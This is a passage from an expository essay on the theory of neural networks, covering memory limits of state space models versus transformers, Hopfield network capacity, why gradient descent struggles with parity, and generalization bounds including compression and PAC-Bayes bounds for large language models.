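Some language models read a text one token at a time and keep a run-time state of fixed size, which they update after each token. Older recurrent networks and newer state space models such as Mamba both work this way. Suppose the state has s bits and the task is to read a string and then repeat it. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state. There are 2^s states, so it can produce at most 2^s different outputs. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if L is greater than s, the model must get some of them wrong. Its chance of copying a random string perfectly is at most 2^(s − L).

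Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this limit and noted that it holds however many parameters the model has. The weights are the same for every string, so they cannot record which one the model has just read. Their example is a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, which can hold about 2,050 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With two more tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is below one in a billion.

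Transformers avoid the limit because their run-time state grows. For every token it has read, a transformer stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key that attention uses to find the token and a value that attention retrieves. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the original string, and writes the token that follows them. This works as long as no sequence of that many tokens occurs twice in the string. The width needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but the memory for keys and values grows in proportion to the length, as the proof shows it must in any model that can copy every string.

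In practice this memory is far larger than the minimum. A transformer with 32 layers, in which each key and each value is a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers, needs about half a megabyte per token. That adds up to 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, although 100,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain less than 0.2 megabytes of information. Many models reduce the memory needed by sharing keys and values within a layer, but it still grows with every token.

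Jelassi and colleagues also trained both kinds of model, with about 160 million parameters each, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. They then tested models that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, giving each one a made-up phone book and asking for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

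The counting limit does not explain all of Mamba's failures in these tests. The larger Mamba models failed to copy natural-language passages that their state had enough bits to hold. In a related task, models had to find a short sequence in a string and write what followed it. On long strings, state space models did badly when they were given the sequence after the string, but perfectly when they were given it before, because they could then ignore everything that did not match and needed little memory.

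### Hopfield networks

A network can also have far more run-time states than patterns it can store. The standard example is a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units, each either +1 or −1, and every unit is connected to every other. A stored pattern is one setting of all the units. If the network starts from a damaged version of the pattern, the units should correct each other until they restore the original.

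For a set of stored patterns x, the weight between units i and j is

w_ij = (1/N) × the sum of x_i·x_j over all stored patterns

so it is positive if the two units agree in most patterns and negative if they mostly differ. To update a unit, one multiplies the values of the other units by their weights, adds up the results, and sets the unit to the sign of the sum.

With 1,000 units, the network has 2^1000 states, about 10^301. Yet it can reliably store only about 138 random patterns, because the patterns share the same weights and interfere with each other. When the network is in a stored pattern, the sum for each unit is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus a contribution from every other pattern. Two random patterns agree on about half of their units but rarely on exactly half, and the small imbalance acts as noise. For p patterns and N units, the noise has a standard deviation of about √(p/N),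 which is 0.37 for 138 patterns and 1,000 units.

A unit flips to the wrong value if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, this happens to about four units in 1,000. Each wrong unit then adds to the noise in all the others. With up to about 0.138 × N patterns, the errors settle at under 2 percent of the units. With more patterns, the errors set off further errors, and the network drifts into a state that resembles none of the stored patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated this threshold in 1985.

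The rule that sets the weights limits this network before the storage limit bP does. The 138 patterns contain 138,000 bits, and the network has 499,500 different weights, so it stores only 0.28 bits per weight. Each unit is in effect a single-layer network, and Morris and colleagues cite early research that found such networks can store up to 2 bits per parameter. Choosing each unit's weights separately to reach that figure lets the same 1,000 units hold nearly 2,000 random patterns, although at that load even one wrong unit can spoil the recall.

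Modern variants reduce the interference between stored patterns. In the original network, each stored pattern influences the update in proportion to its overlap with the current state, which is the number of matching units minus the number of differing ones. When the state of a 1,000-unit network matches the right pattern exactly, that pattern has an overlap of 1,000, while a random other pattern has an overlap of about 32, positive or negative. The ratio is about 30 to 1, which a few hundred patterns together can overcome. If the influence grows with the cube of the overlap, the ratio is about 30,000 to 1, and the network can store several million patterns. If the influence grows exponentially with the overlap, the number of patterns it can store can grow exponentially with the number of units.

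The units still have only 2^1000 states. To store more, a network of this kind has to keep the patterns themselves or an equally large set of additional weights. A million patterns of 1,000 units take a billion bits. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention in a transformer is mathematically a variant of this type of network. Its stored patterns are the keys and values, which take up more memory with every token.

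## Learnability: functions a network can represent but training does not find

Networks rarely fail to learn a function because they lack storage. Parity can be described in one sentence, and a few units can compute it, but gradient descent often fails to find the right weights.

### Parity as a search among 2^n functions

Let s be the number of ones in the input. One layer of ReLU units computes parity as

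output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + …

Each new unit reverses the slope, so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps alternating. Seven bits need seven units, and the small network from earlier has 40 in its first layer. If the weights on some bits are zero, the network computes the parity of the other bits. There are 2^n parity functions of n bits, one for each subset, and a network with about n units can compute any of them.

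Suppose a learner has to work out the subset for one of these functions, picked at random, from labeled examples. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough to determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds it. For 100 bits, this takes about a million elementary steps.

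### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Gradient descent does not solve equations. It follows averages over examples, and these averages are nearly the same for every parity.

To see why, write the bits and the answers as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, so that a parity is the product of the bits in its subset. Let f(x) be the network's output, y(x) the target, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight increases. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to that weight is

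average of f(x)·g(x) − average of y(x)·g(x)

where both averages run over all 2^n inputs. The first average does not involve the target. Everything the derivative reveals about the subset is in the second average, the correlation between y and g.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The 2^n parities are therefore perpendicular vectors, and g is a vector in the space they span. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all 2^n parities add up to the average of g². If that average is 1, the mean squared correlation is 1/2^n, and a typical correlation is about 2^(−n/2) in size. For seven bits this is 0.09, which is easy to detect. For 30 bits it is about 0.00003, and for 100 bits about 10^−15.

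With m random examples, the estimate of the average has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal takes about 2^n examples, or about a billion for 30 bits. For a majority of 101 bits, the first gradient already points the right way, because each bit agrees with the answer on 54 percent of inputs. If the function is instead the parity of those bits, each bit agrees with the answer on exactly half of the inputs, and so does the parity of any 100 of them.

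Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, made this argument by calculating how much the gradient varies from one target to another. This variance shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, however complex the network is. Adding parameters gives more correlations to look at, but each is typically just as small. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), the network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

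The argument has two gaps. First, it applies to a parity picked at random, but someone who knows the subset in advance can choose starting weights that give a strong signal for it. Second, it applies to gradients averaged over many inputs, whereas stochastic gradient descent uses a few examples at a time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) both point out that the gradients on individual random inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. The 2018 paper also conjectures that a carefully designed starting point would let gradient descent learn it. A proof that ordinary training fails therefore has to limit the precision of the gradients or set a minimum number of examples per step. Abbe and co-authors have proved results of this kind, as recounted in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case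 Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026).

### Parities of a few bits

The search is smaller if the learner knows that only k of the n bits matter. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible subsets of three and about 10 billion subsets of ten. Barak and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that many kinds of network learn such parities in a number of steps that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. This is close to the best possible for any method based on noisy averages.

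The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, but Barak and colleagues showed that training makes steady progress before the drop rather than finding the answer by chance. For a unit that initially weights all bits equally, the gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of x_i·y(x) times the unit's slope. If bit i belongs to the subset, it cancels out of x_i·y(x), leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise x_i·y(x) is a parity of k + 1 bits, which correlates more weakly with the unit's slope. For three relevant bits out of 100, the two correlations are very roughly 1/100 and 1/10,000. Each step therefore enlarges the relevant weights slightly more than the others, long before the predictions improve.

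Extra units can help training find a function even when the function does not need them. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies an idealized two-layer learner that receives noisy gradients. Computing a known parity of k bits takes only about k units. To discover an unknown parity of k out of n bits, the number of distinct unit behaviors at the start, multiplied by the number of fresh examples behind each gradient, must be on the order of n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. For three bits out of 100 that product is about 10,000, so a learner with ten times as many distinct units can use a tenth as many examples per gradient. The number of parameters therefore affects whether training finds a function, but neither 2^(bP) nor the size of the hypothesis class predicts this trade-off.

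### Sensitivity in transformers

Another reason transformers have trouble with parity is its sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Parity has sensitivity n on every string of n bits. "First", the function that reports the first bit, has sensitivity 1 on every string. The majority function on seven bits has sensitivity 4 on the 70 strings with three or four ones and 0 on the other 58.

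Attention takes averages over the text, so flipping one bit out of n typically shifts an average by only about 1/n. A transformer needs very large weights or strong amplification to turn that shift into a different answer. Layer normalization can provide the amplification because it divides each list of numbers by its standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to zero. But a slight change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, which removes the amplification.

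Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this into a theorem. It covers transformers that answer +1 or −1, compute parity correctly, and use lists of numbers that are long relative to their number of layers. On sufficiently long inputs, even a tiny random change to such a transformer's weights alters its output by a mean square of nearly 1, about as much as replacing every answer with 0 would. Any such solution therefore sits in an extremely narrow valley of the loss.

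Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The valleys in the loss for parity became steeper as the strings got longer, while those for majority and "first" stayed far flatter. At 25 bits, the loss fell to zero just as the steepness rose sharply. So transformers can learn parity on short strings, but Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so their results don't show how often training succeeds. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss and does not prove that gradient descent cannot find a narrow valley.

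### Zero volume for long inputs

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, calculated how much of the weight space such functions occupy. They proved that if a transformer's weights are drawn at random, either uniformly from a bounded region or from certain bell curves, then with probability 1 it has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large input length N. Here L is the number of layers, and D is the length of the lists of numbers the transformer works with.

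Parity and "first" have no strings of sensitivity zero, so by the theorem, the weight states that compute either function at all lengths have a total volume of zero. Majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem does not rule out a positive volume for it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its volume is positive but have not proved it.

The theorem assumes one set of bounded weights for all lengths, fixed position codes, and an output that clears a fixed margin on every string. It also assumes that layer normalization divides by the exact standard deviation. Real software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that with this constant, and under the other assumptions, a network cannot compute any function whose answer depends on the input at all lengths.

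None of this applies to short inputs. For a model with 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, the theorem's bound is about N^59, which exceeds the number of all strings of length N until N reaches about 535. At any fixed length, if some weights compute "first" with some margin, slightly different weights compute it too, so the set of weights that compute it at that length has positive volume. Training only has to come close to a solution that works at the lengths in question. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, all the models learned "first" and majority perfectly, while training on parity failed. Their proof concerns random weights, not gradient descent, although they call "first" provably unlearnable for long enough inputs.

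The result for "first" also depends on how attention is scaled. With bounded weights, no token can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention, so the first bit has little influence in a long text. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, as some models do, lets one token receive a large share of the attention at any length. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured volumes for simple one-layer transformers with this change. The volume for "first" no longer shrinks with n. The volume for majority, tested without position codes, shrinks like 1/(n log n), and the volume for "index", which reports the bit at a requested position, shrinks like 1/n³. The volume for parity is zero once n exceeds the number of ReLU units by more than one, because no weight state of these small models then computes parity.

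Zhu and Chiang trained the models on up to 51 bits and tested them on about ten times as many. Accuracy was 100 percent on "first", 83 percent on majority and 60 percent on "index", so the tasks ranked in the same order by accuracy as by volume. After they redesigned the position codes so that the volume for "index" shrank only like 1/n, accuracy on that task rose to 85 percent. Volume did not always predict accuracy. Adding a different position code to the majority model made its volume shrink much faster, but accuracy rose slightly, to 88 percent.

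### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, worked out what seven theories predict about 19 tasks and compared these predictions with how trained models performed. The tasks included majority, parity, looking up a position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. For each task and input size, they trained a four-layer transformer on between 256 and 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if the best run reached 90 percent accuracy at the largest input size, which was usually 256. For most tasks, accuracy was adjusted for guessing.

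| Theory | Picture of a transformer | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks one earlier position at a time | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuit without majority gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuit with majority gates | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Program that can only count earlier positions | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
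| MPC | Machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Narrow channel from the start of a text to the rest | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | Hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Across the six theories, 34 of the 40 predictions of "hard" were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions of "easy". Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard and calling every task hard would have been right 58 percent of the time. But the difference is also expected because these are theories of expressivity, in which "easy" means at most that some weights solve the task.

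The theories that wrongly predicted a task would be hard left out something attention can do. Theories in which attention picks out single positions implied that majority is hard, but transformers learned it and still solved it at eight times the training length. C-RASP, which cannot look something up by its content, wrongly implied that transformers would fail at the basic task of finding an earlier occurrence of a token and reporting what followed it.

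On parity, the transformers did not even fit their training data. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on those examples was between 50 and 59 percent in the five runs. Only 256 such strings exist, so a small lookup table would have been enough. Several theories had correctly implied that parity is hard, but their reason was that no transformer could express it for strings of every length, which cannot explain a failure at eight bits. The failure comes from the training, and Hahn and Rofin's success at 25 bits suggests that it depends on the training recipe.

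Two other results suggest that training is the obstacle. Transformers failed to learn whether a given connection exists in a graph when they saw only the final answer, but learned it when they got feedback on every connection. They could learn a parity of a few fixed positions, but at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each input length from 64 bits upward.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models on the tasks without written reasoning. The models reliably solved only two kinds of task, both of which amount to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128.

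### Learning with intermediate steps

Writing out intermediate steps changes what the network has to learn. For parity, the model can write the running parity after each bit, so for the string 1101 it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last of these is the answer. Each step is the parity of just two bits, the previous result and the next input bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way reached flat minima of the loss even for strings of about 300 bits.

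However, the training data must contain these steps. If the target is the parity of an unknown subset, the running totals reveal the subset, because they change only when the input has a 1 at a position in the subset. Whoever wrote the steps must therefore have already known the subset, which gradient descent cannot find without them.

With such data, gradient descent can provably learn problems more complex than parity. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved this for a one-layer transformer that tracks a state through a series of actions. If a standard conjecture holds, some of these problems, such as following objects through a series of shuffles, lie outside TC0, the class of problems that a single forward pass is limited to.

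How far the skill extends beyond the training length depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as in running parity, the model can solve much longer problems than it saw in training. With shuffles, many actions move an object from one place to another, which spreads the model's attention over irrelevant steps, so it can solve only problems a constant factor longer. Huang and colleagues proved that training the model on its own solutions can double the length it solves each round, up to the maximum in their set-up.

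Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). They considered an idealized learner that picks a simple transformer consistent with all worked examples up to some length. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, the method it learns is guaranteed to work on all longer inputs only if the problem is in TC0. So although written steps let some transformers solve problems outside TC0, a learner with these restrictions cannot reliably learn to do so at every length.

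The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest entry for a given position. For parity, which is in TC0, Kraus and colleagues describe steps that avoid both. The model writes "even" and "odd" in turn until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input, which requires only counting, and the last word is the answer. For harder problems, they give each position a unique marker and record only changes of value. If the supply of markers grows with the problem, the learner can extend a simulation of any Turing machine to longer inputs. In their experiments, transformers trained on ordinary steps failed on longer inputs even for parity, and the new formats helped.

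*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that C-RASP programs that write out intermediate steps can compute anything a Turing machine can if they use a sufficiently general code for the distance between tokens. But Kraus and colleagues expect common distance codes such as RoPE to remain subject to the limit.

Even when a method extends to all lengths, it may be impossible to know how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP programs in general, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. For a restricted class that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, an exponential length is enough.

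### Worst cases, typical cases and a refuted hypothesis

A proof that some functions in a class are hard to learn is weak evidence that the functions people want networks to learn are hard too. Parity is an extreme case because knowing only part of the input doesn't help predict the output. In most practical tasks it does help, and a single word often gives some indication of a text's topic.

Furman and colleagues studied how easy and hard targets can coexist in one model. They used tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along a tree and can compute parity. They proved that, for every target such a network can compute, no local minimum is worse than the best solution, as long as the weights are no larger than necessary. Parity is still hard to learn because the loss is very flat at a halfway-learned point. For parity on n bits, it is flat to an order of at least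 n/2, so with 40 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 10^−20. Whether training gets stuck depends on the target, even when the architecture and the number of weight states are the same.

Some other hardness results for learning relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

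Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier used the hypothesis to argue that brute-force methods for fitting two-layer ReLU networks are essentially optimal as the number of inputs grows. Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman used a stronger version of it to derive lower bounds on the time needed to fit such networks to within a given error. Both arguments now lack support, although the refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to train. Goel and colleagues' separate proof that the fitting problem is NP-hard still stands. Results that assume only that certain cryptographic problems have no polynomial-time solution also stand, because an algorithm for 3-SAT can run in less than exponential time and still take far longer than polynomial time.

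The gradient argument for parity does not need the hypothesis, because it relies only on the fact that the 2^n parities are perpendicular to each other. Kearns's theorem from the 1990s, which extends the argument to every method that learns from noisy averages, does not need it either. Gaussian elimination solves parity quickly, so the problem is not hard for computers in general.

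## Sample efficiency: how many examples are needed

The classical way to work out how many examples a learner needs starts by counting the functions it has to choose from.

### A guarantee from a count

If a single function is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its error rate on n examples should be close to its true error rate, provided the examples are drawn independently from the same source as its future inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that bound is about six in a million.

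A learner picks its function after seeing the data, though, and the best performer among many candidates is partly lucky. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, it is more likely than not that somebody gets ten heads. To allow for this, we add up the chances that each function in the class H looks more than ε better than it is. The total is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of functions. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

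generalization gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every function in H at once, so it holds for the function that training produces, whatever the training method.

The number of functions affects the bound only through its logarithm, so even a large class can need few examples. With a million functions, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate on new inputs is at most 1.2 percentage points above the training error. A network with a million 8-bit parameters has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. For the same δ and number of examples, the bound becomes 680 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 10 percentage points would take 277 million examples.

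For the class of all 2^128 functions from seven bits to one bit, getting a bound of 0.1 takes about 4,600 random examples. With that many, each of the 128 inputs appears 36 times on average, so the learner has seen the function's whole truth table.

### VC dimension

If the weights are real numbers, |H| is infinite and the formula is useless. The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is used instead. A straight line can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row. No four points allow all sixteen splits, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. On 100 points, lines can produce fewer than 10,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible labelings, even though there are infinitely many lines. The guarantee depends roughly on the logarithm of that smaller number.

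Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has a guarantee of this kind for every source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn describe this as the central result of the classical theory in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) showed that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. The VC dimension can therefore exceed the number of parameters. The paper's construction stores the labels in the binary digits of the weights. The first layer selects one weight, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time, so a deeper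 network can read more labels from each weight.

A network with few weights can label many points in every possible way only if those weights have enough digits. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention an extreme case, the family of curves sin(αx). It has only one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite because a suitable α can give arbitrarily many well-chosen points any labels. If α is stored in 16 bits, it has only 65,536 possible values, so the family can label at most 16 points in every possible way.

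### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether such measures can explain the success of real networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small color photographs in ten categories. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same settings. The table shows the results without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

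| Network | Parameters | New images right, true labels | Training images right, random labels | New images right, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, 3 inner layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 inner layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

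With true labels, all four networks fitted the training images perfectly and did far better than chance on new images. With random labels, they fitted the training images almost as well, and training took only a small constant factor longer, but they could do no better than chance on new images. Storing the labels was not an obstacle, because 50,000 random labels from ten categories contain only about 166,000 bits.

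For the Inception network, the generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The hypothesis class was the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on the class must be the same too. To be valid for random labels, it must be at least about 90 points, which makes it nearly useless for true labels. Bounds based on VC dimension have this defect, as do bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given inputs and is therefore close to its maximum here.

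Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that gradient descent itself found the functions that fit the random labels in the experiment. So even if gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class, that part is also too large, and restricting the bound to it does not solve the problem.

The classical explanation also fails even with the usual measures against overfitting. Adding randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's accuracy on true labels from 85.8 to 89.1 percent, so most of its accuracy did not depend on these measures. The weight penalty alone did not stop Inception from fitting random labels, although it did stop AlexNet.

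Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new images rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks had therefore learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the noise. Such noise limits how small any bound on the gap between training error and error on new data can be. If even the best possible rule gets 20 percent of new labels wrong, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least 20 percentage points, however many examples it has seen. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) conclude that analyzing such cases requires stronger assumptions about where the data come from.

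### Replacing the count with a prior

The derivation of the first bound gives every function the same share, δ/|H|, of the permitted failure probability. Nothing requires equal shares. Suppose we give each function h a prior probability P(h), fixed before seeing the data, and allow it a failure probability of δ × P(h). The shares still add up to at most δ, and the bound for h becomes

generalization gap of h ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

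If all functions have the same prior, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound reduces to the old formula. Otherwise, functions with a high prior get a tighter bound and the rest get a looser one.

A compression scheme provides a convenient prior. If a fixed code describes a function in C bits, the function gets prior probability 2^(−C), apart from a small correction for marking where each description ends. Suppose the network with a million parameters, trained on 60,000 examples, compresses to 5,000 bits. Then ln(1/P(h)) falls from 5.5 million to about 3,466, and the bound from 6.8 to 0.17. A network with a billion parameters that compressed to 5,000 bits would have the same bound.

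Random labels no longer get the same bound as true ones. With ten categories, 60,000 random labels contain about 199,000 bits. A code fixed in advance will almost certainly need at least about that many bits to describe a network that reproduces them all, by the same counting argument that limits storage. The bound on the error rate is then at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

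The prior does not have to be correct, and training does not have to use it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains that a poorly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. The bound applies to the compressed network, so the measured error must include any loss of accuracy from compression.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to regions of weight space. The learner outputs a probability distribution Q over weights, and the bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q. The bound loosens as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior P to Q grows, which measures the information needed to get from P to Q. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and every value in some stretch of length 0.5 works equally well. The stretch covers a quarter of the range, so specifying it takes only 2 bits, while an exact value might take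 16. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this approach produced non-vacuous bounds for networks about the size used to read handwritten digits.

A test set is better than these bounds for checking one trained network. For a single function (|H| = 1) and 10,000 held-out examples, the original formula gives a gap of at most 1.2 percentage points. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than such estimates. The bounds are appealing because they might explain why the network does well.

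### Bounds for language models

A language model's loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each next token using the model's predictions. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so an upper bound on the loss is non-vacuous if it is below that.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such bounds by training networks in a form that compresses well. They generated the starting weights of a 124-million-parameter network from a random seed and trained only a much shorter list of numbers. A fixed procedure expands this list into changes to the weights, so the list and the seed are enough to rebuild the network. The bound also requires an upper limit on the loss, which can otherwise be arbitrarily large when the model gives the actual next token a probability near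 zero. Lotfi and colleagues set this limit by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction.

The bound on the network's loss was 12.12 bits per token, and its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53. The bound on how often its top prediction for the next token was wrong was 96.41 percent, against 99.99 percent for guessing. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture had a loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. So the method gave a meaningful guarantee only for the worse network, which often wrote ungrammatical text. Larger networks trained on the same data did not get looser bounds, and at 849 million parameters the bound was 12.01 bits.

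This first method counts each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token instead. Its bound applies to the average loss when the next token is drawn afresh and the preceding text is kept fixed. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound is non-vacuous even for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 billion bits, so the square root in the formula is about 0.2. Multiplying this by the loss's range of 15 to 20 bits adds 3 or 4 bits per token to the bound.

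This guarantee covers new continuations of the texts in the data, but not new texts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually uncertain enough for this to be a real test. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity the guarantee bounds had a 97.9 percent correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new text for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, such a model has 0.15 bits of weights per training token, or about 0.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The paper's new inequality makes the largest term of the bound proportional to this figure instead of its square root, which reduces the term from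 about 2.5 nats to 1.2. Adding the smaller terms limits the gap to about 1.8 nats per token. This is a fairly informative guarantee, since typical training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of 11.

As models grow at this fixed ratio, the number of parameters per token stays the same, but two of the smaller terms shrink. One depends on how much the loss varies from token to token, and the other on how much rounding the weights harms the predictions. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the models absorb by taking the number of bits needed to encode each batch of text when the model first processed it, subtracting the number needed with the finished model, and adding up the differences. This total grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters absorbed about ten times as much information.

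### What the bounds leave unexplained

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument infers low complexity from the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape. The other compression bounds have the same gap. We can calculate that a network which fits its data and compresses to 5,000 bits will generalize, but the formula doesn't explain why training would find such a network.

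*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* presents these bounds as a solution to the puzzle of Zhang and colleagues, arguing that a flexible class combined with a preference for simple functions is enough for good generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error for a small class on any data, and that no comparable theorem exists for simple individual functions. A function that is short in one code can be long in another. The compression bounds are tight only when functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the world.

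I think the disagreement is less sharp than either side makes it, because the theorem is easy to separate from its application. The prior-weighted bound holds for all data sources, so it does connect a short description to a small generalization gap. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this doesn't explain why natural images and text have short solutions, or why gradient descent finds them. Later sections cover experiments on gradient descent's preference for short solutions.

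Other results limit what any bound of this type can achieve. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs a case in which the true gap is negligible but a PAC-Bayes bound stays close to 1. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks with far more parameters than examples, no bound calculated only from the training data and the learned function can be tight in all cases. Loose bounds could still be useful if they ranked networks correctly, but many do not. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a large comparison by Jiang and co-authors in which many complexity measures from such bounds were higher for networks that generalized better.

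All these guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. The seven-bit learner discussed earlier was trained on examples that fit both "majority" and "copy the first bit". Both rules have short descriptions and zero training error, so both get a good bound, but it applies only to further inputs on which they agree.

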